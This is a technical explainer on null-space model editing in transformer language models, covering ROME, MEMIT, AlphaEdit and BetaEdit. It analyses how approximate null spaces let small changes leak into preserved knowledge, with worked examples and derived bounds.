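# Knowledge leakage from approximate null spaces in language model editing

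## How null-space editing is meant to protect what a model knows

Model editing is the practice of changing particular facts in a trained language model by altering some of its weights directly, without training it again. A developer might use it to bring the name of an office-holder up to date. The same weights also serve a great many other facts, so a change for one fact can damage the rest, and the damage can mount when edits follow one another by the thousand. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to prevent this by confining every weight change to the null space of the knowledge worth keeping, which is roughly the set of directions that this knowledge does not use. On paper the protection is perfect. In practice a small disturbance gets through with each edit, and Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, call it knowledge leakage. ("Leakage" here means disturbance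 of stored knowledge, not disclosure of private or training data.)

### The output matrix as a memory

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The first of the MLP's two main matrices expands the token's vector, a non-linear function acts on the result, and the second matrix maps it back to the model's working width. The editing methods discussed here change only this second matrix, W. Its input is called the key, k, and its output the value, v, so Wk = v.

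The choice of W is based on an experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name until the model mostly lost the answer. Then they restored the original internal states a few at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. They hypothesized that a middle-layer MLP receives an encoding of a subject and outputs properties of that subject, which later layers use.

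On this view a fact is one key-value pair, and editing the fact means changing the value that W returns for its key. For example, suppose an editor wants to change "basketball" to "baseball" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball". To find the key k, the editor runs the model on short texts made of random words followed by the subject's name, "Michael Jordan", and averages the inputs to W at the name's last token. To find the new value v, the editor keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "baseball" when it replaces the old output. Meng and colleagues add a term to this search that keeps the model's predictions for "Michael Jordan is a" close to what they were, so that the edit does not change what the model takes the subject to be. The edit residual, r = v − Wk, is the difference between the new value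 and the one the current weights give.

Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the subject and relation together, while *SUIT* (2025), a paper on another editing method, assigns the subject to the key and the relation and object to the value. The second description fits the procedure better because the last token of "Michael Jordan" comes before any mention of sport, so every fact about a subject shares one key.

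### ROME and MEMIT

Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so before changing W, an editor usually represents the knowledge to be preserved by a matrix K₀ whose columns are keys from ordinary text. W already returns the values V₀ = WK₀ for these keys. Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 such keys from random Wikipedia articles, counting every token in the text, not only the names of subjects. Fang and colleagues also report 100,000 columns, but describe them as encoding subject-relation-object triplets from Wikipedia. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the count for a later method, MEMIT, at about 44 million keys per layer. (The numbers would agree if the 100,000 "samples" behind MEMIT were articles of about 440 tokens each, which seems likely but is a guess.) The editor does not have to store the keys, because the formulas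 below use only their second-moment matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ. C has one row and one column for each entry in a key, so it is 6,400 × 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 × 16,384 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on their experiment. It fits one new pair exactly and disturbs the preserved keys as little as that allows:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v

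Here Δ is the change to the weights and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The solution is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k that lie along directions the preserved keys use heavily and stretches the parts along directions they hardly use. So ROME's changes already favour the directions the preserved keys hardly use, though ROME will still change a heavily used direction if the new fact requires it.

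ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced later the same year, writes a whole batch at once. With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and their target values in V₁, the exact constraint gives way to a second penalty:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the error on the old ones. The leakage penalty λ₁ sets the exchange rate between them. Because WK₀ = V₀, the second term is just λ₁‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λ₁ΔC = 0, where R = V₁ − WK₁ collects the residuals, and hence

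Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λ₁C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J it works upward through six of them, and each layer closes an equal share of the remaining gap.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes MEMIT's objective as having no term for old knowledge, and puts a multiple of the identity matrix where λ₁C should be. The original derivation includes the term, as do the versions that Fang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give. The difference matters because this is the term that AlphaEdit removes. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as one objective with two parts, preservation and memorization, and says the methods differ in how strictly they enforce memorization.

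Most of the test scores used to judge this compromise come from two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert. One record changes the footballer Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset whose targets are true answers. Three scores are commonly reported. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt the editor used, and generalization is the share that succeed on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity measures whether answers about other subjects are preserved. CounterFact tests closely related subjects, such as other linebackers, while ZsRE uses a random unrelated question. The ROME experiments showed that this makes ZsRE specificity an insensitive measure, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

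Papers also differ in what they count as a successful edit. On CounterFact, Fang and colleagues follow the MEMIT paper and count an edit as successful when the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Liu and colleagues require the new object to be the most probable output, which is a much harder test, so efficacy figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

When Meng and colleagues increased λ₁ in MEMIT, specificity rose steadily while efficacy and generalization fell, so no setting was best on all three measures. The combined score peaked when λ₁ was about 10,000. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier methods favoured the new facts and kept too little control over the old ones, so errors accumulated over a long run of edits. Their method makes the error on the old facts zero by construction instead of balancing it against the error on the new ones.

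### Null spaces and projectors in two dimensions

For example, suppose a key has two entries and W has a single row, W = (1, 1). Let the preserved keys be (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), on which W returns 2, 1 and −1. Suppose an edit must change the output on the key k = (1, 2) from 3 to 7, a residual of 4. The smallest change to W that achieves this is Δ = (0.8, 1.6), but it also shifts the output on (2, 0) from 2 to 3.6. The change Δ = (0, 2) also brings the output on k to 7, and it leaves all three preserved outputs unchanged because it acts only on the second entry of a key, which is zero in the preserved keys.

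The vertical axis is the null space of the preserved keys. In general, the null space of K₀ is the set of vectors x at right angles to every preserved key, so xᵀK₀ = 0. (Textbooks call this the left null space.) A change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0 exactly when every row of Δ is in that set.

Nobody can spot the null space by eye in thousands of dimensions, but it can be found from the eigenvalues of C. An eigenvector of C is a direction u that C stretches without turning, Cu = σu, and the stretch factor σ is its eigenvalue. For a u of length one, σ equals the sum of (uᵀk)² over all preserved keys k, so it measures how strongly those keys extend along u. In the example, the horizontal axis has eigenvalue 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the vertical axis has eigenvalue 0.

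The standard tool for finding these directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It breaks any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The singular values are the stretch factors. Because C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its SVD can be written as C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues, which here equal the singular values.

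An orthogonal projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and deletes the rest. If the columns of Û are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Applying P a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. P is also symmetric. In the example, P turns (0.8, 1.6) into (0, 1.6).

The projected update is safe for the preserved keys but raises the output on k by only 3.2, when the edit needed 4. Projecting a finished update removes part of the edit. Searching only among updates that already lie in the null space works better and finds (0, 2).

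### AlphaEdit, step by step

AlphaEdit carries out this search in a real layer. K₀ is awkward to decompose because it has 100,000 columns, so Fang and colleagues first show that C has the same null space. If xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x gives xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = 0. The left side is the squared length of xᵀK₀, so xᵀK₀ = 0.

Next they decompose C, discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not zero, and collect the remaining ones in Û. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Since the columns of Û are perpendicular to all the discarded eigenvectors, and C is built entirely from those, ÛᵀC = 0. It follows that ΔPC = 0 for any Δ whatever, and by the shared null space that ΔPK₀ = 0. Hence

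(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

When ΔP replaces Δ in MEMIT's objective, the preservation term becomes ‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖², which is zero for every Δ. Fang and colleagues drop the term because it no longer helps to choose between updates.

They put two other terms in. The first is a ridge term λ₂‖ΔP‖², which penalises the overall size of the update and keeps the calculation stable (they write it with weight one, while Liu and colleagues use a general λ₂). The second concerns sequential editing, where edits arrive one after another and all change the same weights. Let Kₚ hold the keys of earlier edits and Vₚ their values. The new update should leave those alone too, which suggests a penalty on ‖(W + ΔP)Kₚ − Vₚ‖². If the earlier edits hit their targets, WKₚ = Vₚ and the penalty reduces to ‖ΔPKₚ‖². A method with a term of this kind is history-aware. The full objective is

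minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + λ₂ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

and collecting the terms in ΔP gives the update that the editor adds to W:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λ₂I)⁻¹

Thanks to the ridge term every eigenvalue of the bracket is at least λ₂, so the inverse always exists.

The formula closely resembles MEMIT's. For sequential editing, Fang and colleagues write the MEMIT update as RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. AlphaEdit inserts P, removes K₀K₀ᵀ and adds the ridge term. They say the projection takes a single extra line of code. P depends only on the preserved keys, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it for every later edit.

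The ridge term makes edits fall slightly short of their targets. In the two-dimensional example with λ₂ = 0.1 and no earlier edits, the formula gives about (0, 1.95) instead of (0, 2), and the output on k rises by 3.9 instead of 4. The step that replaced WKₚ with Vₚ is therefore only approximately right, and the history term protects the outputs that earlier edits actually produced, which differ slightly from their targets.

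### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues put the theoretical promise in one line. For any sequence of T edits,

(W + Δ⁽¹⁾ + Δ⁽²⁾ + … + Δ⁽ᵀ⁾)K₀ = V₀

because each Δ⁽ᵗ⁾K₀ is zero and a sum of zeros is zero. They define knowledge leakage as the size of any departure from this equality, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖_F, where Δ may be one update or the running total and the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. With an exact null space the leakage is zero after one edit and still zero after ten thousand.

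The protection extends beyond the sampled keys to any weighted sum of the columns of K₀. Such a key lies in the columns' span, and since the update is linear, W returns the same value for it as before. The theorem does not cover keys outside the span. Fang and colleagues say more broadly that the edited model's output is unchanged when someone queries it about preserved knowledge, but this follows only if the keys behind the query lie in the span. Suresh and Hariharan point out that an editor computes the null space once, from a fixed snapshot of preserved knowledge, and that the guarantee is local to that snapshot. They add that it also depends on the first stage of the method finding the right token and the right module. If it picks the wrong ones, the projector protects the wrong directions.

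The algebra concerns a single matrix, but Fang and colleagues edit five consecutive layers of LLaMA3-8B. If every token in a text produces keys inside the span, the guarantee holds across all five, because each edited layer returns its original output and so passes unchanged inputs to the next. One token with a key outside the span can break the guarantee for the tokens after it, because attention may carry its altered output to them.

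Facts from earlier edits are less protected. The projector is computed without them, so their only protection is the penalty on ‖ΔPKₚ‖², which the optimiser can increase to fit the new facts better.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an edit will succeed. If the new key in the two-dimensional example were (1, 0), it would lie in the span of the preserved keys, so P would send it to zero. AlphaEdit's update would then be zero, and the model would keep its old answer. MEMIT would move the new output part of the way to its target and change the preserved outputs too. The two methods differ mainly in conflicts like this one, where the errors on the new and preserved outputs cannot both be zero. The projector then protects the preserved outputs by ruling out MEMIT's compromise. The original key (1, 2) creates no such conflict. MEMIT's formula gives Δ = (0, 2) for every positive λ₁, which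 leaves the preserved outputs unchanged, so a projector adds no protection.

All of this requires C to have eigenvalues of exactly zero. ROME requires C to have none, because its formula inverts C. Fang and colleagues concede in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, so their experiments treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero.

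## Why the exact null space is replaced by an approximate one

Eigenvalues of exactly zero are rare because editors sample far more preserved keys than a key has dimensions. Once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as there are dimensions, every direction overlaps with at least one preserved key, and projecting onto the exact null space would block every edit. Treating small eigenvalues as zero leaves some directions available for edits.

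### More keys than dimensions

Let d be the number of entries in a key. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all preserved keys k, and each term raises the rank of C (the number of independent directions that C does not send to zero) by at most one. With fewer than d independent keys, the rank stays below d and some direction is still at right angles to every preserved key. Once there are d independent keys, every vector x is a weighted sum of them, so an x at right angles to all of them is at right angles to itself and must be zero. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, P is the zero matrix, and AlphaEdit's formula returns Δ = 0 for every edit, which protects the preserved outputs only by leaving the weights unchanged.

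Gupta and colleagues found the same threshold when they looked for the smallest number of preserved keys MEMIT needs, because its preparation takes 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J. MEMIT has to invert λ₁C + K₁K₁ᵀ, which is possible only if the preserved and new keys together include d independent ones. A single edit therefore needs at least d − 1 preserved keys, which is 6,399 in GPT-2 XL and 16,383 in GPT-J. MEMIT uses 44 million, nearly 7,000 times d in the first model and about 2,700 times d in the second. Even the 100,000 columns in the AlphaEdit paper are six times d for GPT-J.

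A set of more than d keys may contain fewer than d independent ones. At the theoretical minimum, Gupta and colleagues sometimes got a matrix for Llama2-7B that they could not invert. In batches of up to ten edits, this still happened at low multiples of the minimum, which they took as a sign that the keys were highly correlated. A small regularisation term fixed the problem, and they recommend sampling ten times the minimum. An exact null space can therefore still exist with somewhat more than d keys, but it is unlikely to exist with thousands of times d. It would exist if some entry of the key were zero on all text, but GPT-J and the LLaMA models use smooth activation functions, which hardly ever return exactly zero. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues describe C as typically full-rank in practice.

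Full rank requires the eigenvalues to be positive, but they can be arbitrarily close to zero. If keys are highly correlated, most of their length lies along relatively few directions, and the eigenvalues for the other directions can be tiny. Null-space editors use these low-eigenvalue directions.

### Cutting off the small eigenvalues

The editor decomposes C and builds P as before, except that Û now includes every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below a chosen cut-off ε. This is a truncated SVD, and the subspace it selects is the approximate null space. Some of the eigenvalues below ε are positive even in exact arithmetic. The exact construction looks the same in code because it also needs a tolerance for rounding error, but that tolerance only covers eigenvalues that would be zero in exact arithmetic.

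The exact method had ÛᵀC = 0. With truncation, this becomes ÛᵀC = Λ̂Ûᵀ, where Λ̂ is the diagonal matrix of the small eigenvalues treated as zero. PK₀ is no longer zero, so an update ΔP can change the preserved outputs, and AlphaEdit's objective has no preservation term to discourage this. The cut-off still ensures that along any unit direction in the approximate null space, the squared components of the preserved keys add up to less than ε (or average less than ε, if C is an average). The possible change in the preserved outputs also depends on the size of the update.

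Adding one preserved key to the two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the problem. The keys (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) left the vertical axis free. With (0, 0.12) added, the eigenvalues of C become 6 and 0.0144, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. With a cut-off of 0.01, the approximate null space also contains only the zero vector, and the edit is impossible. With a cut-off of 0.02, the vertical axis counts as free, so the update (0, 2) is still allowed. It does not change the first three outputs but triples the fourth, from 0.12 to 0.36.

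The AlphaEdit paper uses an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.01, while Liu and colleagues use 0.02 as their example and attribute a cut-off of that size to AlphaEdit. The released AlphaEdit settings may differ from the published ones, but that is a guess. The choice affects a layer's projector only if the layer has eigenvalues between 0.01 and 0.02, and could change it considerably if there are many.

### Origins in continual learning

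Approximate null spaces were used before language model editing in continual learning, where researchers train one network on a series of tasks and try to stop each new task from erasing the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adam-NSCL, a method for image classifiers. After each task, the method runs that task's training data through the network and records the inputs to every linear layer. It averages the outer products of these inputs with themselves, which gives the same kind of matrix as C, and merges the result into a running average over all tasks so far. During the next task, it projects each Adam update onto the approximate null space of that running average.

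Wang and colleagues prove that the network's outputs on old training data stay the same if every update lies in the exact null space, but they acknowledge that this space is not guaranteed to exist. They therefore use a relative cut-off, treating eigenvalues as zero if they are no larger than a constant a times the smallest eigenvalue. The reasoning comes from principal component analysis, which summarises data by its few most important directions. If the large eigenvalues account for nearly all of the matrix, little is lost by ignoring the rest.

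They computed R, the share of the sum of all eigenvalues that comes from eigenvalues below the cut-off, for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. With *a* = 50, R ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.023 across 20 layers. No layer had an eigenvalue of zero, but in one layer the eigenvalues ranged from roughly 0.00002 to 500. This supports the idea that real layers have directions their inputs barely use, though language model layers could have quite different spectra from those of an image classifier.

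A low R also did not prevent forgetting. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that, by the end of training, Adam-NSCL had lost 2.98 points of accuracy on earlier tasks on CIFAR-100 split into 10 tasks, 3.66 points with 20 tasks, and 7.19 points on TinyImageNet with 25 tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to important weights and has no projector, lost 2.83, 3.72 and 6.71 points. Adam-NSCL still finished with higher average accuracy on all three, but its projector gave no clear advantage in forgetting. Truncation may not be the only cause of the forgetting, since these scores come from test images and the covariance matrix comes from training images.

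*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) starts instead with the most used directions. It protects directions in order of use until they hold a chosen share of the total squared length of the inputs, such as 99%, and leaves the rest free. In a test on scrambled handwritten digits, the first layer held most of the network's weights. The researchers protected 95% of the total in that layer, leaving up to 5% unprotected, and 99% in the others, so that the network could still learn new tasks.

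Later descriptions often omit the word "approximate". *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) uses Adam-NSCL but describes its projector as built from eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, and refers readers to the original paper for details. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a software library for continual learning, gives the relative cut-off correctly but then says that the updates "strictly avoid interference" with earlier features, which is true only when the null space is exact.

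*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the term "null space" to the current weights instead of the inputs. It decomposes the weights and confines new training to directions where they are small, which requires no stored data. But many keys may still have large components along a direction that W maps to nearly zero, and a change along it would alter the outputs for all of those keys. The guarantee in the previous section requires a null space of the keys.

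### What a cut-off of 0.01 means

The effect of a cut-off of 0.01 depends on whether the editor computed C as a sum or an average over keys. The eigenvalues of a sum over n keys are n times those of the average, so a cut-off of 0.01 on a sum over 100,000 keys corresponds to 0.0000001 on the average, which would leave far fewer directions free, perhaps none. With a sum, the number of free directions would also shrink whenever the editor sampled more text, even if the new text used every direction as often as the old. The eigenvalues of an average stabilize as the sample grows.

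The AlphaEdit and BetaEdit papers both write K₀K₀ᵀ, which is a sum, but the matrix used in practice is probably an average over keys. Liu and colleagues run MEMIT with λ₁ = 15,000. In the MEMIT paper this weight multiplies an average, so old knowledge counts as much as 15,000 typical keys against each new one. Applied to a sum over 44 million keys, the same weight would leave a new fact with almost no influence. In the notes published with their code, Fang and colleagues say that it builds on MEMIT's code, and they supply a ready-made "cov" (covariance) matrix for LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's cut-off therefore most likely applies to an average. In that case, a value of 0.01 means that the typical preserved key extends about 0.1 along the direction (the square root of 0.01), and 0.02 means about 0.14.

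The scale of the keys matters for the same reason. Multiplying every key by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. In the ResNet-18 spectra, the largest eigenvalue is about 2,000 in one layer and 0.6 in another, so a cut-off of 0.01 would be 1/200,000 of the maximum in the first and 1/60 in the second. Rules that compare eigenvalues with one another do not have this problem. For example, an invented layer with six directions might have eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.05, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.00025. If the keys were 10 times longer, or if C were a sum over 100 keys instead of an average, all six would be multiplied by 100 but their ratios would stay the same.

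| Rule for calling a direction free | Free directions | Free after multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue up to 0.01 (AlphaEdit) | 2 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue below 0.02 (BetaEdit) | 3 | 0 |
| Up to 50 times the smallest eigenvalue (Adam-NSCL) | 2 | 2 |
| Outside the directions holding 99% of the total (Gradient Projection Memory) | 4 | 4 |

Relative rules also have weaknesses. Adam-NSCL's rule depends entirely on the smallest eigenvalue, which rounding errors affect most. The 99% rule can free directions with quite large eigenvalues if a few others are even larger.

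Averaging can also leave rare facts partly unprotected. Suppose the key for some obscure person has a squared length of 100 and appears once among 44 million sampled keys. It adds at most 100/44,000,000, or about 0.000002, to the average along its own direction. If no other key used that direction, the person's name would have to appear about 4,400 times before the eigenvalue reached 0.01. In practice the key would overlap with many others, so P would protect part of it. The rest would lie in directions that the editor treats as free, even though the fact was in the sample. The average reflects how often and how strongly text uses a direction, which is a poor guide to how much would be lost if the outputs along it changed.

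### Room to edit

A lower cut-off protects more and leaves less room for new facts. The cost shows up in the part of the new key that survives projection, Pk. For one edit with no earlier edits to protect, AlphaEdit's formula simplifies to

Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (λ₂ + ‖Pk‖²)

and so the output on k moves by the fraction ‖Pk‖² / (λ₂ + ‖Pk‖²) of the residual. Liu and colleagues set λ₂ to 10, following Fang and colleagues. At that setting, an edit to a single layer closes half the gap when ‖Pk‖² is 10 and nine tenths of it when ‖Pk‖² is 90. Lowering ε can only remove directions from P, so it can only make Pk shorter. If the editor reduces λ₂ to compensate, the edit succeeds but the update gets larger: closing the whole gap takes an update of size ‖r‖/‖Pk‖, which grows without limit as Pk shrinks.

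Raising ε lengthens Pk by adding directions that the preserved keys use more. If ε exceeds the largest eigenvalue, P becomes the identity matrix and AlphaEdit no longer protects the preserved keys. MEMIT would still protect them, because its λ₁C term penalizes changes along each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue. A projector instead either allows changes along a direction without penalty or blocks them entirely. With ε at 0.01, it allows changes along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0099 but blocks them along one with an eigenvalue of 0.0101. The two directions are too similar to justify such different treatment, and later methods soften the cutoff in various ways.

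To test one side of this compromise, Saha and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence, then computed ΔWx, the change in a layer's output on an input x from an earlier task. This is knowledge leakage for a single key, a term the BetaEdit paper introduced five years later. As they raised the protected share, the changes clustered closer to zero, the network forgot less, and average accuracy improved. They expected that protecting too much would eventually hurt new learning, but in this test the benefit to old tasks outweighed any such harm.

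This drawback was easier to see when the tasks had little in common. After a sequence of five image datasets, including house numbers and photographs of clothing, 78% of the directions were protected. Saha and colleagues say that no new learning is possible once the protected directions fill the space, and that a fixed network could not absorb hundreds of such tasks. *LibContinual* likewise notes that the restricted space makes both Saha and colleagues' method and Adam-NSCL less able to learn new tasks. AlphaEdit does not run out of directions in this way because its fixed projector keeps the same number free after ten thousand edits as after one, though the edits have to share them.

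### Knowledge outside the sample

An editor who protects fewer keys than there are dimensions can have an exact null space. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEdit's construction to vision transformers that classify medical images. The protected keys come from "anchors", by default 500 training images that the model classifies correctly. Each anchor contributes one key, recorded at the classification token, a special token that gathers information from the whole image. K₀ therefore has 500 columns and a rank of at most 500. In ViT-Base, a common size of vision transformer, the inputs to the MLP's two matrices have 768 and 3,072 entries, so an exact null space of at least 268 dimensions would exist whichever matrix the editor changed.

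X-Edit still uses a cut-off of 0.01, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe as a safeguard for numerical stability. When there are fewer anchors than dimensions, the cut-off mostly serves that purpose. The computed eigenvalues for truly free directions are tiny instead of exactly zero, and the cut-off treats them as zero. It may also do the same to a few eigenvalues that are small but genuinely nonzero.

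Most of the edited models lost some accuracy, although they should have kept nearly all of it if truncation were the only source of damage. Test accuracy fell by 0.36 points on blood cell images, 0.50 on retinal images and 1.00 on skin lesions, and rose by 0.23 on images of abdominal organs. On two liver fibrosis tasks it fell by 5.68 and 4.25 points, which is eight and six images out of 141. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, losing 56.74 points on the second fibrosis task, so the projector was clearly useful. But the test images were not among the anchors, and the theorem covers a test image only if its keys lie in the anchors' span.

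K₀ does not fully cover even an anchor image, because it contains no keys for the image's patch tokens, which the edited matrix also processes. The edit can therefore change the outputs for these tokens, and attention in later layers can carry that change to the classification token.

These losses are largely sampling error, which is damage to knowledge that K₀ does not represent. Truncation error is damage to knowledge that K₀ does represent, along directions that the editor ignores. Adding keys reduces sampling error but eventually creates truncation error. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues enlarged the anchor set on a collection of tissue images, test accuracy held up better. However, each new independent anchor also removes one dimension from the exact null space, until none are left. Language model editors use millions of keys, far more than enough to exhaust the exact null space, so they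 need a cut-off.

Even a large sample has sampling error. When C has full rank, every possible key lies in the span of K₀, so no knowledge is strictly outside the sample, but the eigenvalues can still misrepresent how heavily the model uses each direction. For example, a model may use a direction heavily for program code or Swahili conversation but hardly ever for English Wikipedia articles. The eigenvalue computed from Wikipedia would then be small, and P would allow edits in that direction. Suresh and Hariharan's point that the guarantee is local to a fixed snapshot also applies here, since every eigenvalue comes from that snapshot.

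Gupta and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think that a modest sample is enough to estimate the common directions. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored about as well with 32,000 preserved keys, twice the theoretical minimum, as with 44 million. But the scores came only from CounterFact, and they did not test long runs of edits or general abilities. An editor's leakage figure, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, covers only the sampled keys, so it cannot show whether the sample was adequate. To detect sampling error, the editor would have to compute the same norm on keys from other kinds of text.

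## How much a single projected edit leaks

Liu and colleagues abbreviate knowledge leakage, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖_F, to "KL", which usually stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Papers on model editing use both measures. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that penalises changes to important weights more heavily. It defines the harm done by an edit as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. Leakage instead measures the change in one weight matrix's raw outputs, counting every entry equally. The same leakage may therefore change the model's answers a lot or hardly at all, depending on how later layers use those entries.

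### Leakage along each direction

Since WK₀ = V₀, leakage is simply ‖ΔK₀‖_F. Its square is the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔK₀K₀ᵀΔᵀ, which is ΔCΔᵀ. Replacing C with UΛUᵀ splits this sum into one term for each eigenvector uᵢ:

leakage² = σ₁‖Δu₁‖² + σ₂‖Δu₂‖² + σ₃‖Δu₃‖² + …

Here ‖Δuᵢ‖ is the strength of the update along direction i, and the eigenvalue σᵢ shows how heavily the preserved keys use that direction. With an exact null space every term is zero, because wherever σᵢ is positive the projector makes Δuᵢ zero. With an approximate null space, the terms for the blocked directions are still zero, but the kept directions can have eigenvalues of anything up to ε. Replacing each of those eigenvalues with ε can only increase the sum. The squared strengths ‖Δuᵢ‖² add up to ‖Δ‖²_F, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one. Hence

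leakage ≤ √ε ‖Δ‖_F

Because the leakage limit depends on the square root of the cut-off, a small cut-off can allow more leakage than its value suggests. A cut-off of 0.01 allows leakage of up to 0.1 times the size of the update, and reducing that limit tenfold requires a cut-off of 0.0001.

If C is an average over n keys, as it probably is in practice, the same formulas give the root-mean-square change in output per key. The Frobenius norm of the change over all the keys is √n times larger, or about 316 times for 100,000 keys. Leakage figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of keys or both averaged.

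Sugawara and Okada (2026) use a cut-off of 0.02 in *FedAlphaEdit*, a paper about combining edits from institutions that cannot share their data. They say this follows AlphaEdit's released code. That would explain why Liu and colleagues attribute 0.02 to AlphaEdit although the AlphaEdit paper gives 0.01. At 0.02, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.14 times the size of the update.

Sugawara and Okada also give a bound. They write the update as Δ = DP and assume that ‖PK₀‖_F is at most some number, which they also call ε, though it is not the eigenvalue cut-off. The leakage is then at most that number times ‖D‖₂, the most that D can stretch a vector of length one. The square of ‖PK₀‖_F is the sum of the eigenvalues of all the kept directions, and a layer can keep thousands of them. In GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries, this sum could approach 128 at a cut-off of 0.02. Its square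 root would then be about 11, while the square root of the cut-off is 0.14. For a single edit, ‖Δ‖₂ and ‖Δ‖_F are equal, so the cut-off usually gives the more useful bound when a layer keeps many directions.

Both bounds require a projector built from the preserved keys. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) instead projects onto the null space of W, which always exists because W has more columns than rows. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about training, every direction the training keys do not use lies in this null space. A guarantee against leakage would require the converse, that the training keys use no direction in the null space, so the √ε bound does not apply to LOKI.

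### Why the size of the update matters

Suresh and Hariharan describe AlphaEdit's central idea as projecting an update so that it cannot disturb preserved facts "regardless of its magnitude". This is true of an exact null space. In an approximate one, an update in a given direction leaks in proportion to its size.

The editor cannot make the update as small as it likes, because the edit has to produce a residual r on the new key k. A projected update acts only on Pk, the part of the key in the approximate null space, so an exact fit requires ΔPk = r. No matrix can stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, so ‖r‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ‖Pk‖. The update must therefore have a norm of at least ‖r‖/‖Pk‖, and Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ/‖Pk‖² has exactly that norm. Combining this with the bound on leakage gives

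leakage ≤ √ε ‖r‖ / ‖Pk‖

For example, suppose two new keys have the same length and residual, but one keeps 90% of its length after projection and the other keeps 10%. The edit for the second key needs an update nine times as large, and the upper bound on its leakage is nine times as high.

It is less clear how much of a typical key survives projection. Yang and colleagues examined AlphaEdit's projector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it almost identical to the identity matrix, with only a few dozen eigenvalues above the cut-off. They conclude that the projector leaves most updates nearly unchanged. But the projector blocks the directions along which preserved keys have their largest components, so it could be close to the identity matrix and still remove most of a key. Keys in this model have 14,336 entries. If the projector blocked 40 directions, its diagonal entries would average 0.997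 whether those directions accounted for 1% or 90% of the key's squared length.

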